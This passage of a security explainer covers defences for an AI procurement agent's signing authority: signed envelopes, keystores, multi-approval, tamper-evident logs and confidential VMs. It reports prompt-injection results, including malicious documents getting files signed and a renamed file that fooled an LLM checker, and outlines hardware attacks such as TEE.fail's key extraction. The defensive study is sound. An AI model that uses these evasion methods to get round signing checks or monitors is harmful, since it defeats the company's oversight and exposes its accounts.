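If the supplier checks the envelope, an attacker who controls the orchestrator doesn't control the machine that decides whether to accept the order. The company then relies on Alder to check properly, although Alder earns money by accepting orders. If Alder shipped $5,000 worth of printers anyway, it couldn't produce a signed envelope that permitted the order, and the company would have good grounds to refuse payment.

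Where suppliers don't accept envelopes, the fallback is a gateway, which has to be separate from the orchestrator in practice. If the same administrator account or update system can change both, an attacker who compromises it can control both.

The agent's key can also move to a signing service that returns signatures but never the key. A hardware keystore is a stricter version, a chip or device that creates the private key internally and never releases it, so reading the computer's memory doesn't reveal the key. Niyikiza recommends different keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools, so that an attacker who takes over a planning agent doesn't get the key used to place orders.

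Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, point out that an attacker doesn't need to read a key held in hardware if they can get the agent to use it. The hardware can't distinguish a request the operator wanted from one that a malicious document caused, which makes this another case of the confused deputy problem.

They measured the difference with three models and AgentDojo's attack text. In 108 runs, the attacker tried to get the wrong file signed. With the key in the keystore but the other checks switched off, this worked 18 times. In another 36 runs, the key was an ordinary file and the attacker tried to get the agent to print it, which worked 8 times. With the full system, none of the 144 attacks succeeded.

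To prevent the system from signing the wrong file, the operator computes the hash of the approved document before the agent reads anything, and registers it through a function that the agent can't call. The system then refuses to sign anything with a different hash. If nobody knows the document in advance, a person has to approve the request.

A language model that compared requests with the user's instructions was far less reliable. It blocked attempts to sign `appendix_b.txt` when the user had asked for a signature on `contract.txt`, but it blocked none of 60 attempts when the attacker named the substitute `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. Sambrook and Sovio therefore treat this model as a way to reduce the number of human approvals and don't rely on it for security.

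Signing took about 10 milliseconds with a software stand-in for the keystore and about 350 milliseconds on a real security chip. The language model added about a second in both cases. The attack tests used the stand-in, which is reasonable because the rule about hashes doesn't depend on the hardware.

These experiments manipulated the agent or its tools, and Sambrook and Sovio exclude a compromised operating-system kernel. Their design also lets a trusted program register the approved hash before it starts the agent. If the orchestrator is that program, an attacker who controls it can register the hash of a malicious document and get it signed. The registration should therefore come from another machine, such as the manager's laptop.

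Nobody knows the procurement agent's orders in advance, so the signing service would have to apply the envelope's limits itself. It should also refuse to sign child envelopes unless the job requires them, because even one gives the attacker authority that lasts after the break-in. With those precautions, the hardware has a clear benefit, because once the company has removed the attacker, it knows that nobody has copied the key.

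### Several approvals, outside records and short lifetimes

A company can require signatures from any two of three managers, on every envelope or only on large orders. This is the main defence against theft of the issuer's key. If each key has an independent probability p of being stolen, a system with one key fails with probability p, and a system that needs two of three fails with probability:

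3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 5 per cent, the result is about 0.7 per cent. The keys may not be independent, though. If all three managers approve orders on a web page that the orchestrator generates, an attacker can show each of them "toner, 60 dollars" and send their devices an order for 5,000 dollars to sign. Each device should therefore generate the order it displays from the exact data it is about to sign.

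Niyikiza wants any extension that adds approvals to specify what data an approval covers, how to check that it is recent, which keys are accepted and how many must sign. People are the other weak point, as Sambrook and Sovio warn that frequent requests lead operators to approve without scrutiny. Their prototype doesn't limit how many requests an operator receives.

A log can help the company find out afterwards what happened, if the attacker can't rewrite it. One technique, which Metere uses, links the entries with hashes:

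hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Changing an old log entry changes every later hash, but an attacker who controls the whole log can recompute them all and produce a consistent false log. The company therefore has to send the latest hash to someone else regularly. If an outside auditor receives it every hour, an attacker who breaks in at 4 p.m. can't alter the morning's entries unnoticed. The company relies on the auditor to keep the hashes safe.

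Even a log that can't be altered will be missing anything the orchestrator never recorded. Alder's own order records can fill that gap, so the company should compare them with the log.

One-hour envelopes would also limit how long an attacker could use stolen authority. The sample envelope still has 17 hours left at four o'clock. Shorter envelopes help only if the attacker can't get the next one, and an attacker who controls the orchestrator can get it from any server that issues envelopes on request. Renewal therefore has to depend on something the attacker can't fake, such as a manager's confirmation or evidence that the orchestrator is still running the approved software.

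### Trusted execution environments

That evidence can come from a trusted execution environment, such as a confidential virtual machine. A cloud company's software can normally read the memory of any virtual machine it hosts, but the processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory and blocks that software from reading or changing it. The processor can also sign a report that identifies the code inside the virtual machine, a process called remote attestation.

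Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, present Omega, a system that runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine on AMD processors. The design has three levels of privilege:

| Level | What runs there |
| --- | --- |
| Highest | A small monitor that controls which memory the other levels can use |
| Middle | Storage, the connection to the graphics processor, and the orchestrator |
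| Lowest | The agents and the language model |

The orchestrator enforces a policy by checking every tool call and every message between agents. A policy can restrict tools, argument values and the number of calls. In one example, an injected instruction requires guitars to always be bought in pairs, but a limit of one purchase blocks the second. The agents can't change the policy or the checking code because the processor keeps them out of the orchestrator's memory.

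Omega starts in measured steps, where "measuring" a program means computing its hash before running it:

1. A security processor on the chip measures the monitor.
2. The monitor loads the firmware, which then loads the operating system's kernel. The system measures both and compares the results with values stored in the monitor.
3. If a value differs, the start-up stops.
4. Omega checks a similar signed report from the graphics processor, where the language model runs, and opens an encrypted connection to it.

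The user then checks the system from outside:

1. The user sends Omega a random number.
2. Omega creates a new key pair. It asks the security processor for a signed report that includes the random number, the hash of the new public key and the hash of the graphics processor's report.
3. The user checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved software.
4. The user and Omega agree on a shared secret using the new key, and the user encrypts all further requests with it.

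The random number shows that the report is new. The hash of the public key ties the report to the connection, so an impostor can't forward a genuine report and substitute its own key. Later reports reuse these measurements and add only what has changed, such as the agent's code, the policy, the input and the result.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of this technology for agents, describes how a verifier can withhold secrets until it has checked such a report. For the office job, a key server could hold the agent's private key and release it only to a machine that runs the approved orchestrator. If an attacker replaces the orchestrator's program on disk, its measurement changes and the server does not release the key. The server could apply the same test before it renews a one-hour envelope.

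Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts Omega's final report, the result came from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the processors' own attestation works.

Omega's delays are modest for long jobs. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the language model 15.6, the agent 1.6 and each pair of input and output about 0.2. Omega can reuse most of these results. Excluding measurement time, each step of an agent's work took 7 per cent longer on average than on ordinary virtual machines and 36 per cent longer than in containers. Omega was 5 to 20 per cent faster than giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine, which takes about 18 seconds to start.

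The tested prototype had neither the separation into privilege levels nor the measured start. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time, so the speed figures are probably close to those for the full design. But the tests did not show whether the separation would keep a hostile agent out of the orchestrator.

### What attestation leaves out

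A trusted execution environment protects the orchestrator from the cloud company, but not from the poisoned plug-in, which is inside the orchestrator. If the approved version contained the plug-in, the measurement matches and the key server releases the key. Forough and colleagues similarly point out that a language model tampered with before measurement will pass attestation and then produce manipulated outputs. A policy with a limit of 2,000 dollars would also pass, even if the manager meant 200.

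An attacker can also exploit a flaw while the program runs. Omega measures its components when it loads them, so if an attacker later uses a malformed message to take control of the orchestrator, its reports will still contain the original measurements. Bodea and colleagues say they don't defend against a component being compromised after it passes validation. That is a large exclusion for an orchestrator that has to process messages from outside tools.

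A company could reduce this risk by putting only the enforcement point and the agent's key in the protected environment and leaving the orchestrator outside. The protected program would be much smaller and easier to inspect, in line with Anderson's third requirement. An attacker who took over the orchestrator would then be bound by the limits in the gateway column of the table.

The cloud company can still switch the machine off. It can also replace stored data with an older copy. For example, a copy of the ledger from before the toner order would show 350 dollars left when the true balance is 170. Omega adds an increasing counter to each stored record to detect this.

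Forough and colleagues rate Omega and six other systems against nine security goals. Omega meets five directly, more than any of the others, and the remaining four only in part. The researchers find no established system that covers an agent deployment from end to end.

The connection may also go to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on attested connections led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The weakness affected products in use, including Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

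### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that attackers can't extract the processor's secrets, which researchers have repeatedly disproved since 2025. In the Battering RAM attack, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory. The board cost less than 50 euros and gave access to protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs brief access to the motherboard, which a data centre's maintenance staff could have.

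Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe an attack on newer servers with DDR5 memory, first published in October 2025. Their equipment cost under 1,000 dollars, while earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about 170,000. They exploited the fact that these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time:

1. While it computes a signature, the processor fills a table in memory with known values. The attacker records the encrypted form of each one.
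2. The processor then looks up entries in the table. A secret number, chosen afresh for each signature, determines which.
3. The attacker matches each encrypted value on the wire with the recorded list, and so learns the secret number piece by piece.
4. From that number and the finished signature, the attacker calculates the private key.

In this way they extracted the key used to certify an Intel machine's reports, even though Intel's system rated the machine as fully trusted and up to date. With it, they could sign reports for software that ran with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors by presenting a report from a different computer.

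The manufacturers replied that they do not promise protection against such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves its earlier position on physical attacks unchanged. In an earlier reply about Battering RAM, Intel (2025) recommended an optional integrity mode on newer processors, which can help against that attack, and advised customers to check the physical security of the machines they rely on.

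Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat secure enclaves are supposed to address. He is right about customers who use them to avoid trusting whoever operates the machine. The manufacturers' position is easier to accept for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears a remote break-in, because the attacker would need someone inside the data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in one.

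Newer attacks weaken the manufacturers' defence. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a board that drops chosen memory writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The board runs at the memory's full speed, takes minutes to install and can forge reports on Intel's confidential virtual machines.

Other attacks need no physical access. In *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), an attacker who controls the host's software redirects data inside an AMD processor, so that the security processor fails to set up the memory protection and does not detect the failure. The attacker can then read and change protected memory and forge reports. XCA's *Mior* (2026) achieves the same results by a different method. Both attacks break AMD's SEV-SNP, which Omega uses. They start from a malicious host, which SEV-SNP is meant to withstand.

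Some attacks only read data, which is enough to steal a key. *SKYFALL* recovers data from AMD's confidential virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host infers secrets from how a program uses memory. Intel says programmers can prevent this leak by following its coding guidance.

A company that releases keys based on attestation should therefore consider what an attacker could get with a forged report. If the key server releases the supplier logins, the attacker gets full access to the company's accounts at Alder and Birch. If it releases only the agent's key, and the suppliers check the envelope, the attacker can order at most 170 dollars' worth of office supplies, and only until nine the next morning.
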